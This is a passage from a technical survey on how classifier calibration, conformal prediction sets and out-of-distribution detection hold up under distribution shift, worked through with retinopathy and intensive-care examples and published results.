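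$$\text{new odds} = 4 \times \frac{0.02/0.98}{0.20/0.80} \approx 0.33,$$

which is a probability of about 25%.

This does not show up in overall accuracy or average confidence. Accuracy has risen, and average confidence is within a point of it because the model is now underconfident about the patients it clears. The expected calibration error has risen from zero to 7.9 points, but computing it requires diagnoses from the clinic.

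The clinic can correct the model's probabilities by multiplying the probability for each class by $q(y)/p(y)$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. It needs to know only its own disease rate, which it can estimate from the share of patients the model flags, using Lipton and colleagues' method. The correction also assumes that the model's probabilities were right at the hospital.

Calibration can fail under covariate shift too, since it is an average over all the inputs that receive the same confidence. Suppose the retinopathy model's answers with 80% confidence are right 82% of the time for clear photographs and 62% of the time for cataract patients. If nine in ten of those answers concern clear photographs, the overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the confidence. If half concern cataract patients, the accuracy falls to 72%. A model that gave the correct probability for every photograph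 would stay calibrated under any covariate shift, but validation can't establish that a model does this.

### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. They also found that a very simple correction worked surprisingly well on most datasets. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's class scores by one number $T$ before the softmax:

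$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The scores 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 67% at a temperature of $T = 1$ and 51% at $T = 2$. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence in every answer, and one below 1 raises it. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the highest likelihood to the correct labels in a held-out set.

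That set comes from $P$, so the temperature corrects the model's average overconfidence under $P$. It can't repair the label shift above, even if it is refitted on labelled data from the clinic. The flagged patients' 80% should fall to 25% and the cleared patients' 95% should rise to 99.6%, but a temperature moves both confidences in the same direction. With two classes, it also can't move a probability across 50%, as the flagged patients' correction requires.

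### Corrupted pictures and foreign ones

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how well temperature scaling and competing methods hold up under shift. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each, which made 80 shifted versions of each test set. They also tested some of the networks on images that belonged to none of the classes in the training data.

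They tested a plain network, a temperature-scaled one, and two methods that average many predictions. An ensemble averages the probabilities from ten networks trained from different random starting points. The dropout method runs one network 128 times, with different units switched off at random each time.

For every method, accuracy fell and calibration error rose as the corruption became more intense. Each cell in the table gives the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile of the expected calibration error across the corrupted versions, in percentage points.

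| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.7, 12.7, 28.8 | 5.7, 10.2, 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2, 4.9, 18.0 | 3.1, 7.2, 12.9 |
| Dropout | 2.1, 3.4, 17.4 | 1.7, 4.3, 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.1, 3.7, 11.0 | 2.2, 3.2, 5.3 |

Temperature scaling kept calibration error low on mildly corrupted pictures, but not on heavily corrupted ones. On a quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions, the error was above 18 points, though this was still better than without temperature scaling. A third dataset contained 37 million online advertisements, and the task was to predict clicks. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing some of the categories in each record with random ones. Here temperature scaling made the median calibration error worse, at 11.3 points compared with 9.7 without it.

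Ensembles were the most accurate method on the corrupted pictures and the best calibrated on the heavily corrupted ones. Disagreement among the networks probably explains much of this. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a network disagree far more on unfamiliar pictures than on ordinary ones, and averaging turns disagreement into lower confidence. If one network is 90% sure of a cat and another is 90% sure of a dog, their average gives each answer at most 50%. Ovadia and colleagues ruled out the greater capacity of ten networks as the explanation, because doubling the width of a single network did not help. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. But averaging can't correct an error when the copies agree on the same wrong answer.

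The study also tested networks on pictures outside their training classes, using photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks and letters for networks trained on handwritten digits. It had no such test for ImageNet. Every answer to these pictures is wrong, so the calibration error equals the average confidence, which can't fall below 10% for a network with ten classes. Most methods produced high confidence on the letters. Temperature scaling produced the most uncertain predictions on the house numbers, although it was not the best method on heavily corrupted pictures. A method's ranking may therefore differ from one kind of unfamiliar input to another.

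Two further experiments mixed familiar cases with inputs from new classes. In one, networks learned to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics and then received posts on ten other topics. Only ensembles were consistently less certain about the new topics than about the old ones. In the other, networks trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA also received DNA from 60 new classes. Even with the best method, answers given with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. That figure depends on how many new bacteria the mixture contains, and the same would be true in a laboratory.

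Ovadia and colleagues describe the corrupted pictures as covariate shift, because a blurred dog is still a dog. But a heavily blurred picture may be unlike anything in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when familiar pictures appear in new proportions, and the foreign pictures don't show that either. The arithmetic of the disease example is still the clearest evidence about new proportions.

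### Newer image models

Results published two years later were mostly more encouraging. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 models from 16 families. Calibration still worsened as corruption increased, but more slowly in two recent families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer. Neither relies on convolution, the main operation in older image networks, which slides small filters across the picture. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary pictures, but better calibrated on heavily corrupted pictures.

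Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration under $P$ does not usually carry over to shifted data, but Minderer and colleagues found that it largely does. The findings are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of estimating uncertainty using nearly the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different kinds of network. A correction fitted to the held-out data may fix only the errors that appear in those data, whereas a network that is well calibrated without correction may have learned something more general.

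Minderer and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with all such comparisons. The number of groups used to calculate the expected calibration error biases the result by an amount that depends on the model's accuracy. For one family of models, changing the number of groups made the more accurate models appear worse calibrated instead of better.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports a different pattern in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, three models published in 2022 and 2023. These models are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 9.4 points, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with a calibration error of 3.8 points. As the pictures became more corrupted, the newer models' accuracy fell but their calibration improved. On ImageNet-V2, calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the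 newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

The improvement is partly a coincidence, because shift tends to lower accuracy more than confidence. A model that starts out underconfident therefore becomes better calibrated before it becomes overconfident. Suppose a model has 85% accuracy and 76% average confidence, and a shift lowers accuracy by 25 points and confidence by 16. Both end up at 60%. If developers had first raised the model's average confidence to 85% to match its accuracy on the validation data, the same shift would lower confidence to about 69%, nine points above accuracy.

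Hekler and colleagues observed roughly this. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary pictures from 9.4 points to 1.6. But it increased EVA's error by 1.8 and 3.4 points on the two heaviest levels of corruption. A standard step that improves the validation result can therefore remove an unplanned margin of safety.

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on medical images. When they corrupted photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose along with classification error, as in older models. They suggest that the good results on ImageNet came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures, not from the design of the networks. Minderer and colleagues had leaned towards design as the explanation. In their tests, enlarging one family's pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million pictures had no consistent effect on its calibration on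 ordinary ImageNet pictures. Neither study isolates the cause under shift, and Hekler and colleagues' claim about newer models rests on three networks. A model that is well calibrated on web pictures may not stay that way after a hospital fine-tunes it on its own images.

### Calibration under natural shifts

Researchers can control the intensity of artificial corruption, but shifts caused by new scanners and populations may have different effects. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. In one task, grading diabetic retinopathy, the camera, population and disease frequency all change at once, so the results are realistic but can't show how much each change contributed.

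The most reliable correction for a single model was to add pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used for choosing the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one for every ten real cases. This improved calibration under shift on every dataset and did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for the purpose, but it often made calibration worse on data from $P$. The textures probably make the chosen correction more cautious everywhere, which helps when the shift has made the model less accurate. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence enough.

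Ensembles again improved calibration, particularly when Roschewitz and colleagues applied temperature scaling to each network before averaging. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction they used. This is consistent with Hekler and colleagues' results, since a fine-tuned model's calibration can worsen under shift and still be better than that of a model trained from scratch.

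But pretraining doesn't make the corrections robust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large models pretrained on images of the Earth from above. With heavy cloud added to the images, the models' calibration error was 40.0 points, and temperature scaling fitted to clear images didn't reduce it (40.3 points). Ensembles reduced the error somewhat, but it remained large. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, roughly halved the overconfidence with similar accuracy.

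Prompt tuning, a common way to adapt vision-language models like CLIP, adjusts the text that the model compares with each picture and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that tuned models become underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on others. Without tuning, CLIP was 74.3% accurate on those other classes, averaged over ten datasets, with a calibration error of only 4.4 points. A single temperature has the same difficulty here as with the change in disease rate, because the two errors need opposite corrections.

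Some methods try to improve a model's answers by adapting it during use, with the unlabelled images it receives. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) corrects adapted CLIP models by moving their average uncertainty back towards the original model's. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, this correction gave the lowest average calibration error for each adaptation method tested.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

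These corrections are all empirical, and none offers a guarantee about the next patient. Conformal prediction offers one by returning a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%, instead of a single answer with a confidence.

The common version uses a trained model and a separate calibration set of labelled cases. Developers compute a score for each case that is high when the model's prediction was poor, such as one minus the model's probability for the correct diagnosis. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

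This works because the new patient's true diagnosis has a score too. If she comes from the same distribution as the other 99, her score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. Ties can only raise that probability. The model needn't be accurate or calibrated, though a bad model produces larger sets.

However, the guarantee is an average over patients, so it can fail when the mix of patients changes. If the sets cover 93% of patients with clear photographs and 63% of cataract patients, coverage at the hospital is 0.9 × 93 + 0.1 × 63, or 90%. At the clinic where half the patients have cataracts, it is 78%.

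Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee with the density ratio $w$. Calibration case $i$ receives the weight

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

where $x$ is the new input. The threshold is the smallest score at which the calibration cases at or below it have a total weight of 90%. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, it falls if the shift favours easy inputs and rises if it favours hard ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats label shift in the same way, with the ratio for the whole case in place of the ratio for the input.

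Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings, from which a linear model predicts the sound level. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test cases, and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits of the data. The target was 90%:

| Method and test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, no shift | 90.2% |
| Ordinary, shift | 82.2% |
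| Weighted with the true ratio, shift | 90.8% |
| Weighted with an estimated ratio, shift | 91.0% |

The ordinary prediction intervals were the same length with and without the shift, so a user could not have told from them that coverage was eight points short. Weighting restored average coverage, but coverage varied more from one split to the next. Tibshirani and colleagues showed that the smaller effective sample size fully explained this variation.

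### Unknown and infinite ratios

The proof assumes that the ratio is known. A team usually has to estimate it, for example with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones, as in Cai and colleagues' decomposition. Estimation worked well for the wings, but the data had only five input variables, and Tibshirani and colleagues had built the shift in exactly the form that one of their two classifiers assumes. Neither advantage is likely with photographs. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest looking for a simple variable that accounts for the whole shift. If only the age mix differs between a hospital and a clinic, the ratio for a photograph and its patient's age is the same as the ratio for the age alone, and the clinic can get that from its appointment book.

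The proof also needs $Q$ to put probability only where $P$ does, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) restates. An image from the new scanner has an infinite ratio. Its weight then exceeds that of the whole calibration set, so no finite score reaches the required 90%, and the prediction set has to include every diagnosis on the model's list. That set contains the right diagnosis if the list does, but it is useless to a doctor. A very large finite ratio has the same effect. With 1,000 calibration cases whose weights total 1,000, the prediction set includes every diagnosis once $w(x)$ exceeds about 111.

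In practice, the estimated weights may hide the problem. In the wing experiment, one of the classifiers sometimes put the probability that a new input came from the shifted data at exactly 1, which made its weight infinite. For numerical reasons, Tibshirani and colleagues capped these probabilities at 99%, so no weight could exceed 99. Their shift stayed within the support. But a clinic that applied the same cap to the scanner's images could get ordinary-looking sets from 1,000 calibration cases, even though none of those cases came from the scanner and the sets would have no guarantee.

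Even a moderate ratio can weaken the guarantee a team can prove. The 90% is an average over patients and possible calibration sets, but a team has only one calibration set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies guarantees for that one set. In one of its examples, the ratio is 21 in a small region and 0.99 elsewhere. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller. But the region must hold only about 0.05% of the training distribution for the ratios to average 1, and the usual formula then gives an effective sample size of 83% of the original. Much of the apparent loss therefore comes from the crude bound rather than the shift.

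Reweighting the calibration inputs can't restore coverage if the correct answers have changed, because the calibration scores still measure agreement with the old answers. Inputs from new classes also limit coverage. If 5% of a clinic's patients have a disease that isn't on the model's list, even prediction sets containing every listed diagnosis cover only 95% of patients.

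## Confidence on inputs from outside the training data

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both depend on labelled cases from $P$, which include no images from a new scanner or of a new disease. A network still gives a confidence for its answer on such an image. A well-known proof shows that this confidence can come arbitrarily close to 100%. That seems to contradict a well-known set of experiments in which predictions usually became less certain as inputs became less familiar.

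### Scaling an input

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) give the proof in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. It is about networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the units in the earlier one-layer example that output zero for negative numbers.

A ReLU network is a patchwork of linear functions. Among inputs that switch on the same units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so each class score changes linearly with the input. There are finitely many such regions, and each is convex. If $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it moves along a straight line, and a straight line can't leave a convex region and come back. After some point the line therefore stays in one region forever, where the score for class $k$ is

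$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k\cdot x) + a_k$$

with fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. The gap between the two highest scores then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, give or take a constant. With two classes, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

For almost every $x$, the confidence therefore tends to 100%. The exception is a region where two classes have identical $v_k$, which Hein and colleagues find hard to imagine in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, since with a temperature of 2 the input only has to go about twice as far to reach the same confidence. However, Hein and colleagues also prove that if a classifier's scores depend on distance to the training examples and fade as that distance grows, it gives nearly equal probabilities to every class far from the data.

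Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence, although they didn't resemble photographs.

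### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, looked at less artificial inputs. They compared each network's predictions with its optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would minimize average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier with the usual loss, this solution gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. They hypothesized that predictions move towards this solution as inputs become less familiar.

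Each test set's unfamiliarity score comes from a simple classifier trained to distinguish that set from the training data, using equal numbers of inputs from both. For each test input, the classifier estimates the probability that it came from the test set, and the score is the average of these probabilities. The score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier always tells them apart with certainty.

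This score describes a population, and it doesn't distinguish new proportions of familiar inputs from new kinds of input. Kang and colleagues point out that a test set of one familiar kind of input can score high even if the network handles that kind well. In the earlier example, a clinic that saw only cataract patients would score 0.91 with an ideal classifier, although a tenth of the training photographs came from cataract patients.

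Kang and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers with three loss functions on eight datasets. The shifts included corrupted pictures, sketches, skin lesions photographed in another country and product reviews by new users. As the unfamiliarity score rose, the average distance between the predictions and the constant answer generally fell. The result for the reviews is weaker evidence than the others because, to amplify that shift, the researchers kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified. Wrong answers tend to have lower confidence even without any shift, so this selection alone could produce some of the effect.

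One proposed explanation for why a network can become less confident on unfamiliar inputs is that their features shrink as they pass through it. Each layer multiplies its features by a matrix of weights and adds biases, which are constants that don't depend on the input. After training, the weights respond mainly to the directions in which the features of training inputs lie. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly in other directions, so multiplying them by the weights produces smaller numbers, which shrink further in later layers until the output depends mostly on the biases. Suppose the features contribute a gap of 4 between the scores of two classes and the biases contribute nothing. The confidence is 98%, but it falls to 88% if the features shrink by half and to 50% if they vanish.

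Kang and colleagues observed this shrinkage in networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, they also set the features at a late layer to zero, and the resulting output closely matched the constant answer. Some of their networks predicted a number together with a margin of uncertainty. That margin grew on unfamiliar inputs, as expected if outputs move toward the constant answer, so the effect isn't simply that all outputs get smaller.

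They also found exceptions. On adversarial digits, which are altered slightly to cause mistakes, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant answer. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs moved predictions towards the constant answer, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it. The network predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus contain an exaggerated version of a pattern the network has learned to detect.

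The constant answer isn't always cautious, either. If 90% of a hospital's patients are healthy, the constant answer is "healthy" with 90% confidence, which is dangerous if a network drifts towards it on images from a new scanner. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the loss so that the constant answer is a safe action. In one experiment, a correct label scored 1 point, a wrong one scored −4, and abstaining scored 0. A network that predicts these scores for ten equally common classes has a constant answer of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4, or −3.5, for every label and 0 for abstaining. As the inputs became less familiar, the network abstained more often and increasingly outscored a classifier that always chose a label. This was a weak comparison, however, because an ordinary classifier could also have abstained whenever its confidence was below the break-even point of 80%.

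### Direction and distance

The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every feature, whereas Kang and colleagues' explanation requires the features to shrink. Hein and colleagues' result also requires inputs of unlimited size, while Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers only inputs up to a fixed size. A new scanner changes a photograph's colour, texture and sharpness rather than multiplying every pixel value by the same number, and the network's weights may respond only weakly to many of those changes.

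But a fall in average confidence can still leave a great many confident errors. Hein and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network pictures that belonged to none of its ten classes. The last column of the table gives the share whose confidence was above a threshold that 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures pass:

| Pictures | Average confidence | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 95% |
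| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 81.8% |

Confidence fell by 12 to 19 points, in the direction Kang and colleagues would expect, while accuracy fell to zero. A clinic that withheld answers below this confidence threshold would still act on most of these wrong answers.

Hein and colleagues then added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give low confidence on them, including on the variant of each noise image that had received the highest confidence. Average confidence on the house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Average confidence on the other objects, which resemble the training data, stayed at 76.4%.

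### Uncertainty about the model

A different approach is to ask how far the training data determine the answer. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, as when a photograph is too blurred for any specialist to read. Epistemic uncertainty is about which model is right, given limited data. It should be high on unfamiliar inputs because many different answers there are consistent with the training data. For example, if the training data contain only positive numbers, the functions $x$ and $|x|$ fit them equally well but give different answers at $-3$.

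The standard way to separate the two kinds uses entropy, written $H$, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For two classes, it is 0 bits if one class is certain and 1 bit if they are equally likely. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, and average over all the models that remain plausible after training:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

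The last term, called mutual information, is large when the models are individually sure but disagree. Here are three cases with two models that classify pictures as cats or dogs:

| Probability of "cat" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The average probability is 50% in both of the first two rows, but only in the second do the models disagree.

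Nobody can average over every plausible network, so a common substitute is an ensemble. Ensembles' confidence stayed most reliable on heavily corrupted pictures. *probly* (2026) reports that their epistemic uncertainty also separated familiar pictures from very different ones clearly better than a single network did. Evidential models, which train one network to output its own uncertainty about the class probabilities, were among the worst methods at this.

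### A Bayesian last layer

Training several networks takes a lot of computation. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that representing uncertainty about only the last layer's weights in an already trained network can be enough to reduce overconfidence. They used the Laplace approximation, which replaces each of these fixed weights with a bell curve centred on its trained value. The curve is narrow if small changes to the weight would greatly increase the training loss.

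For two classes, let $\phi$ be the features that reach the last layer, $\mu$ the trained weights and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the bell curves. The ordinary gap between the scores is $\mu^\top\phi$. Averaging over the uncertain weights changes it to approximately

$$z = \frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}}.$$

If the features grow by a factor of $\delta$, so does the numerator, but the denominator eventually grows just as fast. Suppose $\mu^\top\phi = 2$ and $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi = 4$. Making the features ten times as large raises the ordinary network's confidence from 88% to virtually 100%. The repaired network's confidence rises from 78% to 83%, and never exceeds 83.2% however large the features become.

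The repair leaves the choice of class unchanged, so it can't reduce accuracy. In this example, confidence still rises as an input moves away from the data, but only up to a limit that depends on $\Sigma$. Wider bell curves lower that limit, but they also lower confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues set the width by looking for high confidence on familiar pictures and low confidence on noise images, so the method was tuned using some unfamiliar examples before the test.

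Their theorem covers only two classes, but they also tested networks with more. These are results for CIFAR-10, where AUROC is the chance that a familiar picture gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one:

| Pictures | Confidence, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1%, 92.8% | |
| House numbers | 62.5%, 45.9% | 0.958, 0.964 |
| Scenes | 74.5%, 57.4% | 0.919, 0.927 |
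| Noise scaled by 2,000 | 98.7%, 17.4% | 0.109, 1.000 |

The repair worked extremely well on the scaled noise, the case the theorem describes. On real pictures, it lowered confidence by about 17 points but barely improved the separation between familiar and unfamiliar ones, because it left their ranking by confidence mostly unchanged. The plain network already separated them well, and its confidence on house numbers was much lower than the 80.0% Hein and colleagues measured, so such results vary a lot with training.

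The repair can fail even on scaled noise. For handwritten digits, it lowered confidence only from 100.0% to 99.9%. The theorem guarantees a limit below 100%, but that limit can be too high to be useful. Applying a more elaborate version of the method to every layer lowered confidence to 55.6%.

### Intensive-care patients

Medical records are a more realistic setting for the ReLU theorem than photographs, because many of their numbers have no fixed maximum and someone can enter a value in the wrong units. The proof also works when only one value is extreme. As that value grows, the input again moves along a straight line, and the gap between the scores keeps growing unless both scores change at the same rate.

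In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested models that predict death in intensive care from a patient's first 48 hours. They used 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and 38,072 at hospitals across the United States. They took 100 randomly chosen variables, one at a time, multiplied each throughout the test set by factors from 10 to 10,000, and checked whether each model was less certain about the altered records.

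Most models became more certain as the values grew. Using their uncertainty to detect the altered records gave an AUROC far below 0.5, which is worse than chance. This was true of plain networks, temperature scaling, dropout and ordinary ensembles. Ulmer and colleagues explain that each network divides the space of possible records into open-ended regions. The boundaries differ slightly between networks in an ensemble, which widens the band of low confidence between regions, but far from the boundaries the networks' predictions still agree.

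Two exceptions were an ensemble whose members each stay close to a different random starting point, and a Bayesian neural network with uncertainty about all its weights. The ensemble's members probably learned more varied solutions. The Bayesian network predicted death poorly, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63 compared with about 0.85 for most of the others, so its uncertainty may only reflect a failure to learn. Two methods that model the records rather than predict death also recognized the extreme values.

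Ulmer and colleagues then left whole groups of patients out of the training data, such as those with epilepsy or those admitted as emergencies, and tested whether the models were less certain about them. The models were noticeably less certain only about newborns. Some of these failures may be harmless, because Ulmer and colleagues suggest that many of the excluded patients have records much like everyone else's, so they wouldn't be OOD inputs in the sense used here. The emergency patients are a clearer problem, because the models were barely better than chance at recognizing them and predicted their deaths significantly worse than other patients' (AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74).

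The opposite happened when the team swapped the two datasets. Records from the two datasets looked almost completely different when plotted together, and the prediction models mostly failed to reliably recognize the new ones as unfamiliar, but they still predicted deaths well. Detecting unfamiliar records is therefore a separate task from detecting errors, and a model that was unsure about every new record would have withheld many good predictions.

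### Whether epistemic uncertainty signals unfamiliar inputs

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied crystals) argue that epistemic uncertainty is, in principle, the wrong measure of how unfamiliar an input is. As training data accumulate, fewer models remain plausible, and with unlimited data the uncertainty about the parameters vanishes. By that measure, no input would then be unfamiliar. But a picture of an aeroplane is just as foreign to a model trained on a billion pictures of cats and dogs as to one trained on a thousand.

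The formula for the Bayesian last layer shows how this can happen. The training loss is a sum over cases, so ten times as many cases make $\Sigma$ roughly ten times smaller. In the earlier example, $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ falls from 4 to 0.4, and the upper limit on confidence rises from 83% to 99.4%. Li and colleagues observed this effect when they used the same type of last layer, on features from an ImageNet network, to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection of unfamiliar pictures got worse and approached that of a non-Bayesian network.

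This argument assumes that enough training data will determine the whole model, but that isn't always true. Training the earlier network on more positive numbers would never have determined its answer at $-3$. Li and colleagues tested a last layer with a few hundred features, which is a favourable case because such a layer is much easier to determine than an entire network. The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet still disagreed on about half of the ObjectNet pictures.

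The same experiment also supports the objection. Two copies gave the same label to 49% of the ObjectNet pictures, but each was right on only about 26%. They must have shared a wrong answer on at least 23% of the pictures, and disagreement between the copies could not reveal those errors. Li and colleagues argue that new classes make this worse. A model that has learned to tell cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck, and other models trained on the same data may do so for the same reason. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which of the known labels is right, and plausible models can agree on that even if none of the labels fits.

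Some later results are more favourable to Bayesian methods. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four ordinary ones on digits and CIFAR-10, using at most 5,000 training examples. The Bayesian scores did better than their ordinary counterparts. This is useful for teams with little data, but it doesn't answer the objection, which implies that the advantage will fade as data accumulate.

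*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) tested three measures of epistemic uncertainty with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs most reliably, though this may depend on the kind of shift.

*Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a model's parameters can become less certain with more training data. It tested networks for graph data, which consist of items and the links between them, with a Bayesian output layer. When the share of the training data in use rose from 1% to 20%, the uncertainty about the weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11. But the uncertainty of the predictions, which an out-of-distribution detector would normally rely on, fell.

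Other graph results support Li and colleagues. *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (2026) compared how well different kinds of uncertainty detect out-of-distribution items on PubMed, a standard graph dataset. For one model, epistemic uncertainty was better than aleatoric uncertainty at detecting items whose features had been altered with Gaussian noise (AUROC 0.994 versus 0.942), but worse at detecting items from classes left out of training (0.643 versus 0.693).

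## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and shifted populations

A clinic that monitors a deployed model has to decide both whether an individual image is too unfamiliar for anyone to act on the model's answer and whether last month's images, taken together, still look like a sample from $P$. A method that does one of these well can be useless for the other. At the clinic where half the patients have cataracts, every photograph is of a familiar kind, so only a large batch can reveal the change. But if one image from a new scanner arrives among 10,000 ordinary ones, the batch looks normal, and only a check on that image can catch it.

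### Scores for a single input

Most detectors for single inputs reuse a classifier that developers have already trained. They compute a number from its output or its features and flag the input if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest choice is the maximum softmax probability, which is just the model's confidence:

$$s(x) = \max_k\, p(y=k\mid x).$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 and scores of 12, 11 and 10 both give 67%. The energy score also takes account of their overall size:

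$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

where $z_k$ is the score for class $k$. The energy is −2.4 in the first case and −12.4 in the second, and higher energy counts as less familiar. Jaziri and colleagues note that energy often separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones better than confidence does. One plausible reason is the shrinking of features that Kang and colleagues observed on unfamiliar inputs, which would tend to shrink all the class scores at once.

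The Mahalanobis distance uses the features $\phi(x)$ from the network's last hidden layer. Let $\mu_k$ be the average features of the training examples in class $k$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features around those averages. The distance to the nearest class is

$$d(x) = \min_k\, (\phi(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_k).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a deviation more weight in directions where familiar inputs vary little. An input 2 units from the nearest average has a distance of 1 if the variance in that direction is 4, and 16 if the variance is 0.25.

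Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass too. This share is the detector's miss rate. (Papers usually call it FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, because they count familiar inputs as the positive cases.)

### Near and far cases

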